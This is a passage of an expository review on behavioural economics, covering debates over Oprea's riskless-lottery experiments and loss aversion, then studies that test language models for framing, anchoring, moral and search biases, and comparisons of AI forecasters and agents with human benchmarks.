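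Oprea concludes that people find even simple gambles hard to value and fall back on shortcuts, which produce the same errors with or without risk. On this view, the price someone puts on a lottery is poor evidence of how much risk they want, and policymakers should not treat loss aversion measured this way as a preference people want respected. Oprea doesn't deny that people have tastes about risk and loss.

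### Did people understand the boxes?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data and argued that the experiment had confused participants. Before valuing the boxes, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about a mirror, and 75% made at least one error. According to Simonsohn's account on Data Colada, the typical person in the remaining 25% valued mirrors at exactly what the mirrors paid and valued lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

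The valuations also showed confusion. About 21% of participants gave incoherent values, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among participants who had made no errors on the questions, the figure was 12%. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 such boxes. That is too far from 21% to come from the same measure, but Sohn likewise found that people who passed the test valued mirrors much closer to their true worth.

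Careless answers alone can create the fourfold pattern, because the price list isn't centered on the correct values. Suppose that 80% of people value every mirror correctly and the other 20% choose at random between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. The average valuation of the 10-box mirror is then 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50, or $4.50 instead of $2.50. For the 90-box mirror it is $20.50 instead of $22.50. The median valuations remain correct. If the same people also answer at random about lotteries, errors in the two tasks will be correlated. Wu (2025) makes this point against Oprea's second main result in the revised abstract in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*.

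*Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) begins its defence with the choice of statistic. Among the 25% who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors in every task still differed from the true amount in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirror and lottery valuations remained about as strong. When people in this group misvalued mirrors, they did so in that direction about three quarters of the time.

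Oprea adds that the questions were there to teach people the rules, and participants could not go on until they had corrected their answers. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Fewer than half of the wrong answers were ones a person would give after mistaking a mirror for a lottery, and only 10% of participants made that mistake consistently. Oprea therefore takes the total number of errors as a sign of low effort. People who made more errors also departed further from average values in lotteries, where they could not have been confused about whether there was a risk.

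These replies deal well with the claim that most participants thought the mirrors were lotteries. They deal less well with careless answering, since a few random answers affect an average far more than a median. Oprea accepts this and says that such answers are the kind of shortcut the mirrors were meant to detect. The remaining disagreement is over whether participants in earlier experiments were equally careless. If they were, their apparent tastes were partly noise as well. If they were more careful, as the much lower rates of incoherent valuations suggest, the mirrors reveal little about them. Oprea had not yet examined those rates in full, but pointed to an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider that found few incoherent choices and similar results.

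Peter Wakker, a decision theorist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, accepts in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025) that people can show the pattern without risk, but he thinks both sides have misjudged its significance. He regards it as support for prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had based the curve of the value function on how people sense brightness, loudness and temperature, none of which involves risk. They also wrote that their decision weights "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences".

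Wakker traces much of the confusion to the word "preference". Oprea uses it for what would really benefit a person, while economists usually mean whatever the person chooses. If preferences are what would benefit people, the conclusion that the pattern does not reflect true preferences repeats what Kahneman and Tversky thought, and if they are what people choose, it is false, because people do choose this way. Wakker is right about Kahneman and Tversky. But loss aversion can correctly describe people's choices without being a reason to arrange their insurance or savings around it, and economists who treated it as such a reason still have to answer Oprea.

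### The newest test

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared risky choices with a riskless version, using more than 4,000 people and 74,000 choices. In the risky version, participants chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. The sure sum was either $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payout, equally often, so someone who cared only about averages would take it half the time. Random answers also pull the result towards 50%, so they can't be mistaken for a preference for safety. In the riskless version, both options paid a fixed amount, and participants had to work out one of them.

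| Version of the experiment | Chose the sure sum, with risk | Chose the "safe" option, without risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 76% | 64% |
| Participants first listed each option's chances and payoffs | 74% | 55% |
| Reminder that the riskless tasks had no risk | 77% | 56% |
| Oprea's format, no reminder | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's format, with a reminder | 76% | 53% |

People were about equally cautious with real risks in every version, but their apparent caution in riskless tasks nearly disappeared when they had help seeing that there was no risk. The common ratio effect showed the same pattern. Participants' lists show why. In 12% of the riskless tasks, participants described at least one option as uncertain, and in those tasks they chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the others.

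The experiment also bears on Oprea's reading of the comprehension questions. If people who make errors on those questions aren't trying hard, and lack of effort produces apparent caution, then people who make no errors should be less cautious with real risks. In the two versions that copied Oprea's format, they were instead slightly more cautious, choosing the sure sum 81% of the time against 75%. With riskless options they chose the "safe" one 49% of the time, almost exactly as often as they should. In Oprea's own data, however, people who made errors showed somewhat stronger patterns with real risks too.

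Bernheim and colleagues did not test the fourfold pattern or ask people to price gambles, so Oprea's explanation may still hold for prices, where vague answers drift towards the middle of the list. On the riskless tasks, their participants still chose the smaller amount 27% of the time in Oprea's format with the reminder, but these errors ran almost equally in both directions. Difficulty alone can therefore produce many mistakes with little sign of caution.

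The results also do not refute Khaw, Li and Woodford. People with a fuzzy sense of amounts need not rely on it when they can calculate the answer, as in a riskless task. In one of the follow-ups, 82% of participants said they had calculated in the riskless tasks and 48% in the risky ones. Since people cannot calculate how much they mind uncertainty, their impression of an amount may matter more when there is a risk. The experiment does count against the simplest version of the noise account, in which the same distortions should appear whenever two tasks look alike.

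### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

All these experiments use a few gambles, picked to bring out a known effect. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues instead collected online participants' choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They then used neural networks, programs that can learn almost any function from examples, to search for the theory that best predicted the choices.

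They relaxed the restrictions on the search in stages. At first, the network could choose any utility function but had to combine utilities and probabilities as expected utility theory does. Next, it could also choose any function for weighting probabilities, as in prospect theory. Later stages let it value a gamble by any method, first without considering the alternative gamble and then considering it. The gain in accuracy at each stage shows how much the dropped assumption had limited the predictions.

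The network reproduced much of what psychologists had already found, including the advantage of prospect theory over expected utility. But its predictions were best when a gamble's value could depend on the gamble it was paired with. Expected utility and prospect theory, as usually stated, do not allow this, because they value each gamble independently. Peterson and colleagues then found a simpler theory that predicted nearly as well. It has two value functions and two weighting functions, and how a person mixes them depends on the pair of gambles. If this theory is right, a single figure for someone's loss aversion or probability weighting is an average over contexts.

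But online data have their own faults. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas et al., 2024) compared how online and laboratory participants chose between pairs in which one gamble was better in every respect. The online participants chose the better gamble less consistently, and their choices were closer to an even split. A network trained on the laboratory data, with random noise added to its predictions, predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on them. The earlier networks had therefore learned, in part, how inattentive people are online. The finding that context matters may still hold, but the size of the effect is harder to know.

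### Mistake or adaptation?

Many economists now study the thinking behind such choices. Benjamin Enke, one of the researchers on the Nairobi experiment on stakes, reviews this change in *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics* (2024). Among articles on behavioural economics in the five leading journals, the share about the limits of individual thinking roughly doubled between the early 2000s and 2023. Enke argues that interest grew because the field had accumulated too many separate anomalies, with different theories for risk, delay and shopping even where the behaviour looked alike.

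To show how hard an ordinary decision can be, Enke asks readers to choose between a 30% chance of $120 and an 85% chance of $40. The first is worth $36 on average and the second $34, but few people can say at once how much extra risk $2 is worth to them. Enke sorts the ways in which people simplify such problems into five groups:

- They make rough estimates, and so respond too little to differences that matter. The fourfold pattern may be one result, and the tendency to treat weak and strong evidence too much alike another.
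- They judge an option by comparing it with something else, such as a reference point.
- They concentrate on the few features that stand out, come to mind or seem important.
- They treat a new problem like a familiar one.
- They mark down or avoid whatever they can't evaluate.

Most of these ideas are not new. Representativeness and availability would fit easily under the third and fourth headings. But researchers can now measure the noise and vary the difficulty of a problem, which lets them predict when an anomaly should grow or shrink. Enke admits that nobody has derived the five from a common principle, so economists have replaced a long list with a shorter one. He also thinks that many departures from standard theory do reflect what people want.

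Whether a simplifying strategy counts as a mistake depends on what we assume the person has to work with. Someone who takes a sure $10 over an even chance of $22 gives up $1 on average. If they have only a fuzzy impression of the amounts, this is the best choice available to them, and adjusting such impressions towards the usual range reduces errors over many decisions. But someone who works out that half of $22 is $11 can do better in this case.

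Bernheim and colleagues suggest calling a choice "improvable" if a planner with the same information and aims as the person, but able to calculate perfectly, would change it. A shortcut can then be improvable without being a mistake, if it saves enough effort to be worthwhile. This distinction fits resource rationality. Calling a choice improvable requires knowing what the person wanted, and calling it an adaptation also requires showing that it serves the person well in the problems they usually face, or at least that it changes in the right direction as those problems change.

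Frydman and Jin come closest to meeting the second requirement, because people's perception became more precise for the amounts they saw most often. There is much less reason to call careless answers on a price list adaptive, except that they saved time on a task that paid only one participant in five.

The first requirement is harder to meet than it seems, because people who doubt their choices may not be admitting an error. Oprea found that participants who thought they might have chosen badly showed the fourfold pattern more strongly. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident. In riskless tasks, 52% of the main reasons concerned the decision itself, such as not understanding the options, compared with only 22% in risky tasks, where the most common reason was that the chosen option might not pay.

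People also remained cautious when they understood the offer. Those who correctly listed a gamble's chances and payoffs took the sure sum 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who got the list wrong. The riskless tasks showed that a correct list does not guarantee a good decision. But an adviser who treated caution over small bets as a misunderstanding would mostly be correcting people who had understood the offer.

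## Language models given the same tests

Researchers now give many of these tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which is called fine-tuning. One reason for the tests is that a systematic error in a popular model could affect many decisions, since banks already use language models for customer service, financial advice and risk assessment, as Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. Some psychologists also hope to use models in place of human participants, which makes sense only if models respond as people do. *Just Be Human* (2026) instead uses the tests to detect models that pose as human respondents.

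In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave classic problems to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and found several human-like errors, including a framing effect. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), another team reported in 2023 that intuitive errors had mostly disappeared in later chat models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) also reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the old errors on the classic tests.

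### Problems the models have already read

Textbooks and websites describe these experiments, including the trick and the right answer, and the models learn from that text. A model that says Linda is more likely to be a bank teller may have applied the conjunction rule or remembered the answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) separates the two by adding to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asking whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement, which the description now states. The researchers present the solution by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, as an example of a memorised puzzle corrupting the answer to a new one.

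Memorization can also distort models' results on questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall the items of widely used psychological questionnaires, knew how to score them, and could adjust their answers to reach a given score.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), the most thorough study of the problem, reports 41,904 trials. Each experiment came in its textbook form and in an invented form with the same structure, and the prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. One experiment was Solomon Asch's test of conformity, in which people judge the length of a line after several others have all given the same wrong answer. Asch's participants gave the group's wrong answer in about a third of these trials. When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI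 model with downloadable weights, never gave the group's answer. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83% of the textbook trials and 39% of the invented ones. In its conforming answers, it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer. Two models from Meta's Llama family hardly conformed with either prompt.

The name may have triggered recall of how Asch's participants behaved, or it may have acted as an instruction to conform. Either way, the result is not evidence of a general tendency to yield to group pressure.

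Anchoring did not depend on the name. For the same model, the anchor had no effect on estimates of a real quantity it could recall, but almost completely determined estimates of an invented one. Bose points out that relying on the anchor may be sensible in the second case, because it was the only information available. Inventing new problems prevents a model from repeating answers it has already seen, but can also leave it with no better basis for an estimate than the anchor.

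### Beliefs, preferences and longer thinking

Bini and colleagues gave 12 models six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and are all from 2024 or earlier. One pair of preference questions, from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, shows what they were testing:

- Someone who has just received $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more.
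- Someone who has just received $2,000 chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000.

Both questions offer a sure $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second.

The more advanced models were more human-like on questions about preferences and more often right on questions about beliefs. Of the six preference questions, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning on people's ratings teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them work out statistical facts.

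Memorising training text could produce the same pattern. Textbooks give the right answer to a question about beliefs, but for a question about preferences they mostly report what people chose. So a model that remembered more would look more rational on the belief questions and more human on the preference questions. Less famous tasks gave a similar split, which suggests memorisation isn't the whole explanation. For example, larger models forecast a random series more accurately, but their investments depended more on how striking a share's price chart looked.

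These models answered without the long reasoning that newer ones generate before they reply. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether such reasoning makes choices more consistent, using the four conditions behind expected utility, such as the rule that preferences must not run in a circle. Models from several families broke these conditions less often with reasoning switched on. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small model far weaker than the strongest of December 2026. With reasoning on, it switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout became larger. It showed little loss aversion and took stated probabilities almost at face value.

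Under expected utility theory, a cautious person who gives up some average winnings can still be consistent, so the model's greater consistency is better evidence of rationality than its indifference to risk. That indifference was also unstable. When the prompt told Qwen3 to feel fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Even without such a prompt, it strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one.

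By contrast, Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that bias did not fall reliably as models thought longer. The study gave seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, 30 short management scenarios with different limits on thinking, in 12,350 trials. The scenarios covered six biases from the benchmark by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Only anchoring went in the human direction, and the effect of framing was reversed. A one-line instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, although five are too few to be sure.

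The experiment varied the amount of thinking less than planned. GPT-5.1 produced about 117 tokens, or pieces of words, whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192. The tasks also differ from those of Tak and colleagues. A model that thinks longer about a gamble can calculate the gamble's average payout, but no calculation gives the right answer to a management dilemma.

### Changing the words

Chandramouli and Gernand tested framing in six models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick). None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. The models made 11,519 choices between a safe and a risky way of dealing with a disease, a storm, a wildfire or a threatened fund. They chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points more often when the prompt described the outcomes as gains than when it described them as losses. The average gap in studies of people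 is about 22 points.

In some trials the models could read cards with details of the two options before choosing. With up to four cards, the gap for GPT-4.1 fell from 62 points to 4, but for GPT-4o-mini it rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards contained reasons against the gamble, so GPT-4.1 may simply have chosen the safe option more often.

A study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, which Chandramouli and Gernand summarise, found that conversational models were sensitive to framing and reasoning models were not. Longer thinking may help because converting the number of deaths into the number of survivors is simple arithmetic.

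Arithmetic can't determine how much to spend on a product such as jam. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 models 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The models included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a practical necessity. All 12 models chose the premium product more often when it was a treat, on average more than twice as often.

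People do much the same. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, this is because thinking of a purchase as a treat makes a buyer care more about quality and less about price. They varied prices and quality slightly and measured how strongly ten of the models responded. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes, close to the 25% expected if each change were a coin toss. Another 12% showed the opposite of both, and the rest showed one. The models therefore matched people's choices without the shift in priorities that is supposed to cause them. However, the researchers took the human pattern from earlier studies and did not test people on the same questions.

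Responding to the prompt is not necessarily an error, since someone buying a treat may well want the better product. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring what the user would like. That could explain why longer thinking did not reduce the effect in any of four Qwen3 models and increased it in two of them.

### Moral advice

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on 22 dilemmas. People tend to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action, and the models showed this omission bias more strongly.

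Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no" however a question was put, an error that people hardly make. For example, someone whose roommate has a serious problem during an important call might ask whether to leave the call and help, or whether to stay on it. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent. Reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

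Fine-tuning a model into a chatbot seems to cause both biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) report a different kind of inconsistency. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded, more than 5,000 trials in five experiments. In one, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then learned that one of the two had performed surgery and estimated again. Their second estimates came close to what Bayes' rule implied given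 their other estimates, as did those of 294 people in an earlier study. But when the models judged a person who had reasoned the same way, they condemned that person even more strongly than people did.

The hospital question is a weak test of Bayesian reasoning. In at least 99% of trials the models said that no nurses perform surgery. If so, whoever operated must be the doctor, and a model can reach the right answer while ignoring base rates. The harsh verdict also breaks no rule of probability, because a listener can object to someone voicing an accurate estimate. The charge of hypocrisy depends on a principle of fairness, that people and models should judge others as they judge themselves.

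### Models that look things up

The newest systems often search for information instead of answering from memory. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are a release or so behind the strongest models of December 2026. They built 1,000 fictional worlds, each made up of 19 to 29 short documents, so no model could have read the answers before.

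To test for anchoring, they put three documents on the first page of search results, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. They then swapped the order of the two conflicting documents. In a control, the models received all the relevant evidence at once. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table gives the effect of each change on errors, in percentage points.

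| Model | Wrong document first, model searches | Wrong document first, all evidence supplied | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | +42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | +34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | +21.5 |

The control was also easier because it supplied five documents in full, while a searching model had three actions, enough for one search and two documents. Search engines usually put better results first, so trusting the order may be a good habit that fails in these worlds.

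The models made similar errors for different reasons. Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer when it opened the document with the right one, so its errors came from not opening it. MiniMax M2.5 opened that document in most trials and still chose the wrong answer two times out of three. A user's wrong suggestion led GPT-5.6 Sol to search in ways that often missed the opposing evidence, whereas MiniMax usually found that evidence and was misled anyway.

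Models also judge other models' answers, and newer judges are not clearly less biased. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests of bias on judges including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for the much older GPT-4o.

### What a shared error shows

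A model and a person can make the same mistake for different reasons. Xiao and Yu also tested sunk cost, the tendency to persist with a failing plan because of the effort already spent on it. After a record of ten failed steps, Opus 5 changed strategy 15 percentage points less often than after an equally long neutral record. People may persist because they feel responsible for their earlier decisions. But describing the failed work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference, so the models may just be continuing a pattern in the text.

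The most obvious source of the errors that language models share with people is copying from human writing. A model's training text may have described the experiment, or the model may have learned a habit from ordinary prose. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that everyday language carries traces of people's biases, including their response to positive wording.

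Rewording a familiar problem can reveal that a model is repeating a remembered answer. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, reproduced people's ratings of 30 moral scenarios. When the researchers changed a few words in ways that altered the meaning, people changed their ratings, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed theirs.

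Using new problems does not remove a habit that a model absorbed in training. Testing for such a habit requires comparing models that differ only in their training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) approximates this comparison for 32 biases by exchanging fine-tuning data between models and repeating the training with different random seeds. It traces the biases mainly to pretraining, the original training on text. The "no" bias in moral advice apparently comes from fine-tuning instead, so biases need not all have the same origin.

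If errors come from limited computation, more computation should reduce them. This is easier to study in models than in people, because researchers can count the tokens a model generates. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave DeepSeek and Qwen models puzzles in which two of several variables determine an outcome. With few variables, the models mostly checked one pair after another. With many, they more often used each observation to eliminate pairs. Hu and colleagues interpret this change as resource rationality. The result shows that the method changes with the difficulty of the puzzle, but it does not show that the models weigh accuracy against effort. They may have learned from human solutions which method suits which puzzle.

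Oprea's boxes of money would provide a sharper test. Paying the average of the boxes removes the risk and leaves only a calculation. If longer thinking removed the fourfold pattern in both the risky and riskless versions, limited calculation would be the likely cause. If the pattern remained only in the risky version, the model would more probably have acquired a human attitude to risk. The boxes would need new amounts and a new story because Oprea's paper is now available as training data.

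A third possibility is that models and people both read the question as ordinary language, and its wording implies the answer they give. Researchers could test this by giving models DeKay's versions of the disease problem, which vary what each option leaves out. If a model's framing gap shrank, grew and reversed with the same omissions as people's, both would probably be responding to what the wording implies. If the gap stayed the same with complete descriptions, the model would more likely be reacting to words such as "die" and "saved".

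*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) makes a similar comparison with base-rate problems. It uses 24 newly written scenarios, each with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, and presents the numbers in two ways. It measures how much a model's answer changes when only the base rate does, which gives the weight on prior odds in Grether's equation. If changing only the presentation raised that weight towards 1, the difficulty would be in reading the problem, as it often seems to be for people.

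*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found patterns of internal activity in Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 that distinguished prompts encouraging a bias from prompts discouraging it. Suppressing these patterns reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. But the prompts said outright whether to trust the shortcut, so the patterns may represent that advice rather than the bias itself. Llama's performance on other tasks hardly changed, while Qwen's fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers suppressed its biases of judgement.

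## People as a standard for artificial agents

Comparing a program with people can serve different purposes. A program that stands in for people, for example in a trial run of an experiment, should match them, including their mistakes. A program that forecasts or diagnoses should do at least as well as people. A program that acts on someone's behalf has to infer what that person wants, mainly from their past choices. Whether a human bias is an error or an adaptation matters differently for each purpose.

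### Matching people

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level from human-like systems. A human-level system gets at least as many answers right as people do. A human-like system gives a similar spread of answers, is unsure about the same questions and makes the same kinds of mistake, even if it scores lower.

Many tests of human-likeness are never given to people. Ying and colleagues took 30 items, each with one official answer, from each of nine widely used tests on subjects such as moral judgement, irony and other people's beliefs. When 117 people rated the items on a sliding scale, they agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is below the 50% expected by chance. People gave one remark, "There's nothing wrong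 with the quotations or discussing her art," an average supportiveness rating of 69 out of 100, but the official answer was "unsupportive". A model that gave the official answer would score well on that item even though its answer was unlike people's.

Ying and colleagues think the spread of people's answers is the proper standard for questions without a correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny. When there is a correct answer, as in a mathematical proof, they warn that copying human errors may be counterproductive. Choices between gambles are an intermediate case, because one gamble may pay more on average, but no calculation determines how much risk a person ought to accept.

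A program that predicts how customers will read a letter has to reproduce their biases whatever the cause. The cause matters when conditions change. Higher stakes, for example, should help people who stop thinking early to save time, but not people who lack a method, as the Nairobi experiment suggested. Developers need to know which kind of bias a model has learned from answers in one setting before they can rely on it to predict answers in another.

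A program that does a task in someone's place has less reason to take the shortcuts people take. A shortcut that saves a person an hour may save a computer only a fraction of a second, so a program that copies it makes the same errors for little benefit.

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama language model to match people's choices. They trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in words, with more than 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 participants. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of participants held out from training better than the models psychologists had built for particular experiments. It also predicted choices in experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure.

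Centaur's critics mostly question what this success proves. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks like people from one that reaches the same answers in another way. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur proposes no mental mechanism, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data not produced by people.

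The objection resembles Bowers and Davis's complaint that Bayesian models can fit anything, but Centaur's predictions about new people and altered tasks could have turned out wrong. Someone who only wants to predict people's choices can therefore use Centaur without knowing how it works. The objection matters more to anyone trying to explain a bias, because Centaur can reproduce errors and adaptations equally well without showing which is which.

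Matching a population on average is also easier than matching a particular person. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which uses language models to model individuals' decisions across different psychological tasks, notes that it is still unclear whether such models are faithful enough to stand in for people.

### Beating people

A program can do better than people and still be wrong. One that answered 30% to the mammogram question would be much more accurate than Eddy's physicians, but its estimate would be almost four times the correct value.

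Comparing people with the ideal answer raises the opposite problem, because they may lack the time or memory to reach it. A third measure, which Stuart Russell called bounded optimality, is the best that an agent could do with the resources it has. For a machine M in an environment E, it is the performance of

best program = the program l, among those M can run, that maximises V(l, M, E)

where V is the average value of what the machine achieves when it runs l. A faster machine can run better programs, so it has to meet a higher standard. The measure splits an agent's shortfall into two parts:

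ideal − actual = (ideal − best possible with these resources) + (best possible with these resources − actual)

In the betting example from the discussion of anchoring, someone who knew the exact chances would win 75% of bets, and someone who could imagine only one case per bet would win at most 67%. If a person with that limit wins 60%, they fall 15 percentage points short of the ideal. Eight of those points come from the limit, and the other seven are avoidable.

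Nobody knows the best program that a human brain could run. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, looked for a substitute in chess, a game in which even the strongest computers cannot find the perfect move in most positions. They studied 106,391 moves by top professionals in tournaments from 2014 to 2017, in three steps:

1. A chess program far stronger than any person, searching 21 moves ahead, judged the best move in each position.
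2. The same program, restricted to searching 12 moves ahead so that it played about as well as the professionals, chose its own move in the same position.
3. The researchers measured how much worse than the best move the professional's and the restricted program's moves were, in units equal to the value of a pawn.

If a professional's move gives away 0.19 pawns and the restricted program's gives away 0.30, the professional has beaten the benchmark by 0.11. The two did equally well on 60% of moves. The table shows, in percentage points, how circumstances changed the professional's chance of doing better or worse than the program. The first two rows compare with roughly level positions.

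| Circumstance | Professional does better | Professional does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by more than half a pawn | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| Behind by more than half a pawn | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| Each extra hour left on the clock | +3.9 | −2.5 |

The researchers suggest that players may try harder when behind because they dislike losing, as prospect theory would predict. They also point out that players who are ahead may choose safer or simpler moves, which need not be a mistake, since a player wins by checkmate and gets no credit for extra pawns. The result for players who are behind also depends on the measure, since they did slightly worse than the program when the researchers measured the size of the differences instead of counting them.

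Professionals who moved quickly departed from the program more often, but they also did better relative to it. Strittmatter and colleagues take this as a sign of good intuition. But players probably move fastest in positions they already understand, so the result does not show that thinking less improves a move.

The restricted program is also only a rough stand-in for bounded optimality. It plays about as well as the professionals but with different resources, since it checks positions far faster than any person could, while they rely much more on recognising patterns. People also often beat it, so its play can't be the best possible with their resources. It is useful for showing when people's play gets better or worse, but not how much of their shortfall is avoidable.

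Even after an event such as an election, the correct probability of the outcome is usually unknown, so researchers compare forecasters with one another by accuracy. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals for each season, where zero is a tie.

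| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities each team gave to what happened. If the professionals gave 70% to an event that then occurred, a gap of 20 points means the bots gave it about 57%, and a gap of 0.26 points means they gave it 69.8%. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer gap more than nine times out of ten.

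Even so, whether bots have reached human level depends on which people and which bots one compares. Four of the professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports a similar result on another test. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, so both tests compare bots with people who forecast much better than the average person.

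A forecasting score measures how closely forecasts match what happened, so it is the same whether a forecaster's habits count as biases or as good shortcuts. But the distinction affects how far a program could surpass professional forecasters. Professionals may lose accuracy through avoidable errors or because the events are hard to predict from any available information, and a tie with a program is consistent with either explanation. A program without those errors could beat them by a wide margin in the first case, but no program could do much better in the second.

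### Learning what people want

A program that books travel, manages savings or chooses insurance for someone needs information about their preferences. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict choices from a person's goals, from inverse models, which infer goals from choices. An inverse model needs a forward one, because a choice is evidence of a goal only if one knows how people with that goal would choose.

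In work on making AI systems act in line with human values, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common forward model is

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × utility)

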